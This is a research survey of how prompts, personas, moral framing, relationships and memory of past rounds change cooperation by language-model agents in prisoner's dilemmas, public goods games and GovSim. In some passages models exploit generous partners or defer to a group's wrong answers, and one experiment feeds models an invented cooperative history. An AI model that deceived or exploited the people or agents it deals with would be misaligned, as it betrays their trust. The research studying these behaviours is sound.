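A persona can have its intended effect without making the model reciprocate. With its own previous move held constant, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cooperated 17 percentage points less often after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected.

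### Friends, enemies and neutral colleagues

A prompt can establish whom an agent should cooperate with by naming the other agents and describing how they get on. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in GovSim, a simulation in which agents fish from a shared stock that collapses if they take too much. Each agent's prompt included scores for the attitudes between pairs of agents, where 1 meant kindness and affection and −1 meant hostility and resentment, along with instructions to consider these attitudes in every decision. Other versions scored how much agents trusted one another's statements, or how readily they followed one another's proposals.

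The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, with five runs per condition. The first three have no reasoning training. Qwen-3-32B has an optional thinking mode, but it is unclear whether the researchers turned it on.

Sustainability was scored out of 100, based mainly on how long the stock survived and how often agents overfished. In groups of three, GPT-4.1 scored over 80 points higher when all relationships were positive than when all were negative, for each of the three kinds of relationship. Across all four models, positive relationships led to clearly higher scores in 10 of 12 comparisons. The two uncertain results came from Qwen-3-32B. In one of them, it scored 21 points lower with positive influence than with negative influence, but the difference was within the margin of error.

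These gaps do not reliably show how much friendly relationships help. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with fully positive relationships as with none in the prompt, so its large gap in the smaller groups probably reflects harm from hostility. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B sometimes gained from positive relationships and sometimes lost. Llama-3.3-70B gained 41.0 points from positive relationships when four of them linked the five agents in a chain, but only 0.3 when four linked them in a tree.

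In 11 of 12 comparisons using groups of three, agents told that all their relationships were neutral scored lower than agents told nothing about relationships. A neutral description is therefore not a safe baseline for measuring the effect of a friendly one. The lower scores may arise because people rarely mention that a relationship is neutral unless they mean that it is cool.

Friendly relationships can also weaken other abilities. Shen and colleagues had teams of three models debate factual and scientific questions, and the teams were less accurate with fully positive relationships than with no relationship text in 10 of 12 comparisons. In one team, 32.0% of the questions on which the models initially disagreed ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer when influence scores were positive, compared with 11.2% when they were negative. An agent that defers to its friends may therefore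 help preserve a fish stock but be less useful when somebody needs to point out a mistake.

### Rivalry between groups

Relationships can also divide agents into opposing sides. In people, competition between groups can strengthen cooperation within them, especially when members also meet repeatedly. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) looked for this effect in three small open models that can reason before answering: Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 reasoning and Cogito 14B. Every five rounds, the model also drafted a plan, criticised it and revised it.

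Six copies of a model played a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas under three conditions. The first had no teams, and each player tried to get the highest personal score. In the second, two teams of three competed for the highest group score, and players met only rivals. In the third, players met both teammates and rivals and pursued both goals. The prompt called the choices "action_a" and "action_b" to avoid suggesting which one was cooperative. The researchers ran each tournament five times per model.

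| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

In Qwen3 and Phi-4, cooperation was highest when players met both teammates and rivals, and most of the increase came from matches between teammates. Tonini and Galke interpret this as the effect of an external enemy. But the prompts also set different goals across conditions, which may be enough to explain the result. Two teammates earn 6 points between them if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. An agent trying to maximize its group's score should therefore cooperate with teammates even without any rivalry. In terms of welfare weights, the prompt gave teammates a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0.

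First-round cooperation is harder to explain this way. Players did not yet know which team their opponent belonged to, but they still cooperated more when there were teammates and rivals than when there were no teams (39% against 27% for Qwen3, and 43% against 29% for Phi-4). The confidence intervals overlap slightly for both models. Players that reason about the group score might also cooperate on the chance that their opponent is a teammate, since 6 of the 15 matches were between teammates.

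Cogito broke the pattern by cooperating most when it met only rivals, although giving points to rivals does nothing for the group score. It also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so Tonini and Galke suspect that it did not understand the game well enough to respond to the teams.

These experiments show higher cooperation in models that reason, but much of it is selective. Phi-4 cooperated less when grouped only with rivals (13%) than when there were no teams (21%). A company that used a team-based prompt to improve teamwork among its own agents could make them less cooperative towards agents from outside the company.

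### Moral stories

A story can also make one option morally right without assigning the model a character or a team. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) uses three such stories for a prisoner's dilemma and a two-player public goods game. In one, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In another, rival AI companies can respect or violate users' privacy. In the third, rival makers of household cleaner can pay to make their product environmentally safe. Each game also has a neutral version with no moral content.

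The researchers gave the agents no explicit goal. Each agent played repeatedly against a partner that always cooperated or one that always defected, and in half the set-ups a low payoff in any round meant bankruptcy. All nine models had to think step by step, and three were trained reasoning models. The table shows average cooperation rates, counting partial contributions in the public goods game as partial cooperation.

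| Model | Trained to reason? | Neutral | Moral story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | No | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Thinking off | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Thinking off | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 0.0% | 7.9% |

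Moral stories raised cooperation in every model, including all three reasoning models. This is some of the best evidence that wording alone can make a reasoning model more cooperative. But the increase averaged 16 points in the reasoning models and 29 in the others. DeepSeek-R1 with a moral story cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3 without one. However, the same stories raised V3's cooperation more than R1's, which widened the gap between them from 4.9 to 7.4 points.

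The increase is more impressive given the payoffs, because the pool did not grow in the public goods versions of the stories. The players split equally what they had paid in, so a contribution of 93 returned 46.5 to the contributor and gave 46.5 to the partner. A model that cared only about the two players' money would contribute only if it valued the partner's money at least as much as its own (a welfare weight of at least 1). A model with a lower weight needed a further reason to contribute, which had to come from the contract, the environment or the users' privacy.

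Most models cooperated most in the contract story and least in the privacy story, even though misreporting hurts only a business partner, while privacy violations hurt users who have no say. Backmann and colleagues suggest this is because the players are partners in the contract story and competitors in the other two. Another possible reason is that the contract contains an explicit promise, so the model has less to infer.

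Every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and the risk of bankruptcy also lowered cooperation. Rewording the set-ups had a much smaller effect, with three paraphrases of each of two set-ups changing cooperation by an average of 1.8 points in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

The stories' effect on reciprocity differed between models. Backmann and colleagues measured how often a model's move matched its partner's previous one. The partner always cooperated in half the set-ups and always defected in the other half, so a model that ignores its partner would match about 50% of the time. With a moral story, o3-mini's rate fell from 68.1% to 55.9%, which suggests that much of its extra cooperation went to partners who never returned it. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 49.2% to 60.7%. It adjusted to its partner in the environmental public goods game but defected consistently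 in the environmental prisoner's dilemma.

### Norms for judging other players

Social norms also affect cooperation by determining who gets a good reputation. People often help strangers who have helped others, a pattern called indirect reciprocity. It depends on a shared rule for judging what others do. The simplest is image scoring, under which helping is good and refusing is bad, whoever the recipient is. Other norms also take the recipient's reputation into account. Under all four norms below, helping a person with a good reputation is good and refusing is bad, but the norms differ when the recipient has a bad reputation.

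| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) described such encounters to 21 models and asked whether the person who had helped or refused to help was good or bad. They used 43,200 prompts with different names, settings and wordings. Most models applied a mixture of image scoring and simple standing.

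The researchers then added instructions and reported the effects on four models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 7B. None of these is a trained reasoning model, and the prompt asked for a one-word verdict. All four moved towards image scoring when told that their verdicts could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. When asked whether a verdict rewarded cooperation and discouraged defection, all four became less likely to approve of people who refused to help.

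Instructions without a stated goal had less predictable effects. When the prompt asked the models to imagine being the person they were judging, Phi-4 became more lenient towards those who refused to help bad recipients, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro moved towards shunning, the harshest norm. When asked what would happen if everyone judged the same way, Llama called everybody bad, including people who had helped someone with a good reputation.

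Even the predictable instruction did not necessarily lead to the best norm. Pires and colleagues simulated populations that each adopted one norm, with the benefit of helping set at five times its cost. When everyone shared the same view of each person's reputation, people helped in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Image scoring does poorly here because it gives a bad reputation to anyone who punishes a defector by refusing to help. It has an advantage when people form opinions privately, because it does not require them to agree about the recipient's reputation. In that case, stern judging led to almost no cooperation, while norms close to image scoring sustained a moderate amount.

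A change in how a model judges others may not change how it plays. The models in this study were observers and gave up nothing by calling a defector bad, whereas a player has to give something up to cooperate. A player's strategy is also separate from the norm it uses to judge others. In Li and Shirado's games, for example, DeepSeek-R1 always punished the thief but never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Better judgements could still encourage cooperation if other players see them and act on them, but only testing the model as a player can show whether a shift towards image scoring has restored its cooperation.

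### Detecting a reversed effect

All these instructions leave the model to decide something, such as who should benefit, which option benefits them, or how much to give up. "You are cooperative" leaves all of this open in an interrogation, where the police and the other prisoner both want cooperation. "Choose the option that lowers the other prisoner's penalty" removes most of the ambiguity, but it is close to a stated goal, so a persona made precise enough to use safely loses much of its convenience.

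A tester who wants to keep the persona should run the same game with that persona, with its opposite and with no persona. Without the no-persona condition, a difference between the two personas does not show which one changed the model's behaviour. Han and colleagues gave every player a persona, so their results cannot show whether Qwen3 cooperated unusually little as a cooperative character, unusually often as a selfish one, or both. The tester should also report each model separately, since an average over several models can hide a reversal in one.

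To help locate the misunderstanding, the tester can ask the model, outside the game, which option is better for the other player, whether a higher number is good or bad, and whom it is supposed to cooperate with. Tonini and Galke asked their comprehension questions after each match and kept them out of the prompts used for play, so that they could not influence the moves. If the answers are correct but the effect is still reversed, the next step is to change one feature at a time: the story, the payoff scale, the language, or whether payoffs are penalties or rewards.

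The tester can also read a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of who the model assumes its partner is. The models in the payoff-scale experiment produced no chain of thought, so it is unknown whether reasoning would have corrected Qwen3's reversal or made it more consistent.

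## Prompts about future rounds, reciprocity and everyone doing the same

Welfare weights and personas are meant to change a model's goals. But even a selfish player can have a reason to cooperate if the game continues, because if it defects now, the other player may stop cooperating later. A prompt about later rounds could therefore raise cooperation without asking the model to care about anyone else. Related prompts have the model consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

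### When cooperation pays a selfish player

Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, and after each round there is a probability δ that they play another. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T (temptation), and the cooperator gets S (sucker). Each player gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. A common version sets T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

Suppose also that the partner plays grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates with this partner can expect

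R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, which comes to

T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 2/4, so cooperation is worthwhile if the game is at least as likely to continue as to stop after each round. At the threshold of δ = 1/2, a game lasts only two rounds on average.

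The threshold is also 1/2 in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma. In their public goods game it is 1/3, if one defection would make all three other players stop contributing. These thresholds equal the lowest welfare weights at which cooperation is the better choice in the two games. They match because in both games a player gives up a fixed amount to provide a fixed benefit, and the calculation is the same whether the player values that benefit for the others' sake or expects an equal one back next round.

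The condition shows that cooperation can be rational, but whether it is depends on the partner. Against a player who always defects or one who always cooperates, defecting earns more at every value of δ. Tewolde and colleagues give a general version of the result for games with any number of players and point out that everyone defecting forever is also an equilibrium. A prompt about the future should therefore produce reciprocity at best, and only when the model predicts that its partner will reciprocate.

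### Why the end has to be open

In a true one-shot game, δ is 0, and the condition fails because T is larger than R in every prisoner's dilemma. A known last round causes the same problem, because backward induction removes the threat of losing future cooperation from every round. Some players cooperate until late in the game anyway, as Gemini 3 Pro did, but self-interest alone does not justify this if everyone reasons the same way.

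A prompt about the future therefore can't give a selfish player a sound reason to cooperate in a one-shot game. If cooperation rises anyway, the model either wrongly expects later rounds or is cooperating for another reason. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* describes an example of the second case, in which GPT-4 played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between friends. GPT-4 noted that it would have no later chance to build or repair a reputation, and treated this as a reason to cooperate, because its only choice would show how much it valued the friendship.

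Li and Shirado's prompts differ because they left it uncertain whether later rounds would follow. Telling o1 that the game has an 80% chance of continuing would give it a fact it could not have worked out itself.

Experiments by Tewolde and colleagues suggest that current reasoning models respond to repetition. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas, first as single games and then with a probability of 0.8 that another round would follow. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average rose from 0.07 to 0.59. Gemini 3 Flash went from 0.09 to 0.63 with reasoning on and from 0.13 to 0.65 with it off, while GPT-5.2, set to a low level of reasoning, went from 0.14 to 0.59. Each model played against all the tested models, so its payoff also depended on how its partners played. Even so,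 the reasoning models did much better in repeated games without any appeal to kindness. But the researchers changed the game itself, and a prompt promising further rounds would be false if none followed.

It is less clear that the models weigh the continuation probability as the formula does. Tewolde and colleagues also tried probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma and found little difference. Both values are above the threshold of 1/2 set by their payoffs, so a perfectly rational player would not have changed its behaviour either. A better test would include a value below 1/2. When players met a new partner each round and could see that partner's record, lower continuation probabilities went with more cooperation, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

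### What if everyone fished like that?

People sometimes judge an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it, a test that philosophers call universalization. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turned this test into a prompt for GovSim, the resource-sharing simulation that Shen and colleagues later used to study friendly and hostile relationships.

In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity:

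next month's stock = the smaller of 100 and 2 × (stock − total catch)

If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and fishing ends. A run lasts at most 12 months.

A catch is sustainable if the fish grow back to at least their earlier level, so 2 × (stock − total catch) must be no less than the stock. The agents can therefore take up to half the fish each month. From a full lake, that is 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, so each agent would catch 120 tons over 12 months. If they empty the lake in the first month, they average 20 tons each and catch nothing more.

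Even with the long-run goal, an agent can still gain by taking a little extra. If one agent catches 11 tons while the other four catch 10 each, 49 tons remain in the lake and grow to 98. To refill the lake, the group must catch 2 tons less the following month. If all five share that reduction equally, the agent that overfished still gains 0.6 tons overall, and each of the others loses 0.4.

The universalization prompt adds one sentence to each agent's memory, warning that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the stock will shrink next month. Piatti and colleagues define that amount as the sustainable total for the whole group, but their printed prompt for the factory scenario uses the per-person figure of 10, which is the one an agent can act on. The sentence therefore raises a moral question and also gives the agent a number it would otherwise have to calculate.

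Without the added sentence, most of the 15 models exhausted the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, lasting all 12 months in 53% of runs. Adding the sentence increased survival by four months on average, excluding cases that had already reached the maximum. The table shows average survival in months without and with the sentence for seven of the models. The pasture and pollution scenarios use the same equations as the fishery, with grass or clean water in place of fish.

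| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.8 | 1.0 → 8.2 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12.0 | 3.2 → 12.0 | 3.6 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 12.0 | 9.2 → 12.0 |

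The gains are large but often do not carry over to other scenarios. Llama-3-70B managed fish and clean water for the full year but exhausted the pasture in the first month. One possible reason is that the fishery involves a single quantity, while the pasture involves both sheep and grass. The pasture version of the prompt sentence is also clumsier.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing experiment with three runs per model. With the sentence added, survival rose from 2 to 12 months for both Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B and from 1 to 12 for GPT-3.5, while the two Llama-2 models again failed in the first month. Among the models new to this study, GPT-4o-mini went from 1 month to 12, and DeepSeek-V3 survived the full year with or without the sentence.

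Neither team tested a model trained to reason. The agents in the original study reasoned because the prompt told them to think step by step, so the results do not show how universalization would affect a model like o1 or DeepSeek-R1.

Self-play may also explain some of the prompt's success. In each of these runs, all five agents were copies of one model with nearly identical instructions, and in the original study they gave their most probable answer each time. Asking "what if everyone does this?" therefore came close to predicting what the other agents would do in the first month. The prediction would be much less accurate if an agent shared the lake with four agents from other developers, which might never see the prompt.

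### Predicting the other player's move

Another method, social chain-of-thought prompting, has the model predict the other player's move and then use that prediction to choose its own. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) developed it for GPT-4 in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. *Position* (2024) uses a version with Mistral Large 2 that repeats the model's prediction back to it and asks which option is best "for you". This wording asks for a good reply to the partner's predicted move and does not hint at generosity.

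The method helped most in a coordination game called the battle of the sexes. Two players each choose between two options and earn nothing unless they choose the same one. If they match, the player who prefers that option gets 10 points and the other gets 7. People often take turns getting their preferred option. GPT-4 always chose the option it preferred, even against a partner that alternated, so it matched that partner only half the time.

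When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it predicted the alternating pattern correctly from round five onwards but kept choosing its own favourite option. When it had to predict before choosing, it began to alternate from round five. Alternating was in its own interest because taking turns earns an average of 8.5 points per round, while always choosing the favourite earns 10 points every other round, an average of 5.

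In a prisoner's dilemma, the same prediction step gives a selfish player no new reason to cooperate. In Akata and colleagues' version, the payoffs are 10, 8, 5 and 0 points. Defecting earns 2 points more if the partner cooperates and 5 more if the partner defects, so it is the best move in that round whatever the model predicts. Cooperation depends on how the partner will respond later, which the model is not asked to predict. The games also had a known length of ten rounds.

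The results with human partners fit this analysis fairly well. In the experiment, 195 people played both games against GPT-4, some with the prediction step and some without it. In the battle of the sexes, the step led to more matching choices and higher scores for the people. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated slightly more often with the step, but the people's scores did not differ significantly. GPT-4 gave one-letter answers and had no reasoning training, so the study provides little evidence about reasoning models.

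In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 began by cooperating but never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even if the partner cooperated in every later round. It resumed cooperating when Akata and colleagues mentioned in the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. When the prompt instead said that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round. GPT-4 may have resumed cooperating to repair the relationship after a possible mistake, which would be unnecessary if the partner was certain to cooperate anyway.

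A trained reasoning model may infer its partner's strategy without any such prompt. Das, Dube and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds each, against five fixed strategies. They told the model only that there was a good chance the game would continue. They cut its chain of thought after each sentence and asked which strategy its partner was using and which move the model would now make. The model generally formed a view of its partner before settling on a move near the end of its reasoning.

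Correctly identifying the partner's strategy did not always lead the model to cooperate. It tended to cooperate when it recognised a tit-for-tat partner but defected when it recognised one that always cooperated. In one game it cooperated with such a partner for seven rounds and then exploited it for the remaining 23. A selfish player should do this, so the same prediction step could make a reasoning model less cooperative towards a generous partner.

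The model also ended up with the wrong idea of its partner in almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat. As mutual defections piled up in the record, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects, and defected in return. In 94.6% of the rounds it got wrong, it had identified tit-for-tat correctly earlier in its reasoning. Das, Dube and colleagues always included the statement about the game continuing, so their experiment can't show how much cooperation that statement added.

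### Prompts for long-term thinking

A prompt can also encourage patience in general, without describing a partner or a sustainable catch. In *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences* (2025), Nguyen, Le and colleagues borrowed statements from a psychological questionnaire on how much people consider distant outcomes. Their long-term prompt gave the agent five traits, such as being willing to sacrifice immediate happiness for the future. A short-term prompt gave it seven opposite traits, such as ignoring warnings in the belief that problems will sort themselves out. Both prompts, and a third for a comparison group with neither set of traits, described the agent as wanting to earn as much as possible.

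The agents were copies of Llama-3.1-70B or Qwen-2.5-72B, neither of which is a trained reasoning model. In the main experiment, they chose their moves directly. Two agents collected apples from two areas that held up to five apples each. At every step, the chance that a new apple would grow in an area equalled the number of apples left there divided by five, so an area with four apples had an 80% chance and an empty area had none. The game ended after 50 steps or when both areas were empty.

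Agents without the added traits picked the areas bare early and earned little, and agents with the short-term prompt were even greedier. Agents with the long-term prompt waited or moved to the other area when apples ran low. Their apples lasted longer, and they collected more in total. In groups of nine that mixed long-term agents with agents that had no added traits, the harvest was generally larger when there were more long-term agents.

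The prompt worked much better alongside practical advice. All the agents in the main comparison were told to avoid invalid moves, keep track of past events and avoid uncoordinated actions that could do irreversible harm. When Nguyen and colleagues compared agents with and without this advice, it raised joint reward by about 31 points for long-term Llama agents and 44 for long-term Qwen agents. For agents without the added traits, it added 8 points with Llama and nothing with Qwen.

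In another version, the researchers used no trait prompts and instead shifted the model's internal activity towards long-term thinking by an adjustable amount. Stronger shifts made the apples last longer, but beyond a certain point the Llama agents left apples unpicked when it was safe to take them, and earned less. A test that measured only how long the apples lasted would have missed this loss.

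The long-term prompt also worked in scenarios modelled on GovSim, where agents based on Llama-3-70B reasoned in several stages and talked to one another. With it, they used the resource more sustainably and harvested more in the fishing, pasture and pollution versions. The universalization sentence had not helped the same model in the pasture scenario, although the two set-ups are not identical.

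### A missing calculation or a hint?

These prompts may work by supplying a missing calculation, if the model already aims for a good long-run result but fails to work out what that requires. Or the model may take any mention of sustainability, the future or "everyone" as a sign that the user wants restraint, and comply. The first explanation seems less likely for reasoning models, which probably don't need help with arithmetic as simple as that in Li and Shirado's games.

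Some evidence from GovSim suggests that the extra sentence works by helping models calculate the sustainable catch, not just by hinting that they should hold back. Piatti and colleagues found that models that calculated this catch more accurately in a separate test also survived longer. This is only a correlation, since more capable models tend to do better at both. GPT-4o's catches are stronger evidence. In the reproduction, it survived the full year even without the extra sentence, but each agent caught only about 71 of a possible 120 tons. With the sentence, the catch rose to 116 tons, whereas a mere hint to hold back should have reduced it.

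Other results are harder to explain this way. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a shared house in which housemates must clear rubbish before it piles up, with what they describe as the same mathematics. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-2-13B depleted the lake in the first month but kept the house habitable for all 12 months without a universalization prompt. The prompts for long-term thinking contain no numbers, so they do not supply the sustainable catch.

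The universalization sentence contains both a number and an appeal to what everyone does, so it can't show which one changes the agents' behavior. Researchers could tell some agents only that the group can take 50 tons without shrinking the stock, and ask others only what would happen if everyone did the same. A third group could get the full sentence with a wrong number, such as 15 tons each. Five agents who each took 15 tons from a full lake would leave 25, which would grow to only 50. An agent that checks the figure will reject it, while one that uses the number as a cue will take 15 tons.

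Another test is to remove the benefit of restraint. If the lake refills completely every month no matter how much the agents catch, a model that understands the rules should fish freely, whether or not the prompt mentions the future. A model that still holds back has responded to the wording of the prompt.

The continuation condition gives a sharper prediction for prompts about future rounds. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold probability of another round is 1/2. Raising the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2.5 raises the threshold to 0.8. Suppose the prompt in both games states that the partner plays grim trigger and that another round will follow with a probability of 0.7. A reasoning model that is calculating its own long-run payoff should cooperate in the first game and defect in the second. If it cooperates equally in both, and also when the prompt states that no further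 round will follow, the mention of a future has probably worked as a hint to cooperate.

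## Changing what the model sees of past rounds

Future rounds give a selfish player a reason to cooperate only if it expects its partner to reciprocate, and it bases that expectation mostly on the partner's past moves. A language model knows about earlier rounds only if they appear in its prompt, so whoever runs the game can change what the model knows by shortening, altering or summarizing the record.

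### How a defection stays in the record

*The Memory Curse*, published in May 2026, tested how the length and content of the record of past rounds affect cooperation. Its prompt contained the rules, a statement that there was a 99% chance of another round, and an instruction to maximise long-run points. It then listed each visible round on its own line, with every player's move and the model's own payoff. The history length is the number of visible rounds. The model then reasoned in up to 500 words and chose a move.

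Suppose two copies of a model have been defecting against each other and now try to cooperate. Clearing every defection from the prompt takes two rounds of mutual cooperation with a history length of 2, and 80 rounds with a history length of 80. Until then, either copy may treat the old defections as evidence of what the other will do and defect again, which adds another defection to the record.

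A longer record need not have this effect, because the effect depends on how the model interprets the record. A single defection makes up half of a two-round record, but in an 80-round record it looks like a slip.

Some of the models interpreted the history of past rounds badly. In the study's trust game, two players earn 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. With two rounds visible, a copy of Gemma-3-12B cooperated after a defection to break the pattern. With 80 visible, a copy in round 256 reasoned that its partner always defected, so it should keep defecting to secure its 4 points. The partner was another copy of Gemma, probably defecting for the same reason. In a three-player public goods game with 20 rounds visible, GPT-OSS-20B decided to contribute only after both other players had contributed together, which means no one will contribute first if all three copies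 follow that rule.

### Longer records and lower cooperation

The researchers tested seven models, each playing copies of itself for up to 500 rounds. OpenAI trained two, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, to reason. The researchers prompted the other five to reason. Besides the trust and public goods games, the models played a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Li and Shirado's and a traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, 2 points also move from the higher claimant to the lower one. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.

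In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation stayed at roughly 95% or more once the model could see at least two past rounds. In the other 18, it fell as the model saw more rounds. The table shows cooperation rates for six of the combinations by number of visible rounds.

| Model and game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
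| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0.0% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4% | 0.1% | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2% | 100.0% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The 18 declines vary a lot in size. When the number of visible rounds rose from 2 to 80, Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game fell by 3 points, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell by 85. But GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma whenever it could see any history, so a model's resistance to long records can vary by game.

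The researchers also counted words in the chains of thought. GPT-OSS-20B used defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" slightly less often when it could see 80 past rounds than when it could see two. Its use of cooperative words fell much further, from about 36 to 15 per thousand. Word counts are a crude measure, but these suggest that the model considered cooperation less rather than becoming more suspicious.

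### Showing fewer rounds

The simplest remedy is to show the model fewer past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma decisions with two rounds visible and 20.6% with 80. GPT-OSS-120B's contributions to the public goods game rose from 4.0% to 75.4% when the history was cut from 80 rounds to two. Both are trained reasoning models, and they still reasoned with the shorter history. The change requires no training, and it does not mislead the model as long as the prompt states how many rounds are visible, as it did here.

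Removing the whole history does not restore cooperation: without it, six of the seven models contributed in at most about 11% of public goods decisions. A player that cannot see what its partner did cannot reciprocate, and it has no reason to expect reciprocity from a partner with the same limitation. The best number of rounds to show also differs between models. With one visible round, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated in the trust game and Gemma-3-12B almost never did. With two, both cooperated about half the time.

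These results come from games in which every player had the same short record. A company can shorten its own agent's record but usually not the other party's. To test unequal records, the researchers paired a player that saw two rounds with one that saw 80. In the trust game, the short-memory player cooperated more than its partner in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Llama-4-Scout cooperated 32.3% of the time with the short record and 4.2% with the long one.

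In the public goods game, a short-memory copy of GPT-OSS-20B contributed in 37.7% of rounds, while its two long-memory partners contributed in 5.0%. Each player starts a round with 1 point, and each contributed point returns half a point to every player. The short-memory player therefore earned about 0.86 points a round and its partners about 1.19. It would have earned at least 1 point a round by never contributing.

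Long-memory players did not always reduce cooperation. Llama-4-Scout groups with one or two of them contributed about 90% of the time, compared with 82.6% for groups in which every player had a short memory.

All of these players were copies of the same model, so the pairings do not show how the model would do against a determined cheater. Suppose, for example, that a model sees two rounds and defects only if its partner defected in both. A partner that defects every other round never triggers retaliation. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that partner averages 250 points per round and the model averages 100, no better than it would get from mutual defection. A model that saw 80 rounds would see 40 defections, enough to distinguish a pattern from an occasional mistake.

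A compromise would be to show the model the last two rounds in full and a count of the partner's earlier defections. *The Memory Curse* proposes summaries and selective forgetting as future work but does not test them. A count could provoke the same retaliation as the full record, because it still tells the model about old defections.

### Inventing a cooperative past

Cooperation might fall because long prompts are harder to process, or because long records contain more defections. To separate these explanations, the researchers kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. The table shows the resulting cooperation rates. The last column comes from the main experiment, where the prompt contained only two real rounds.

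| Model | 80 real | 40 real, 40 invented | 10 real, 70 invented | 2 real, 78 invented | 2 real only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 31.6% | 65.8% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2% | 11.6% | 70.8% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 10.6% | 46.0% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 28.5% | 32.7% | 45.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |

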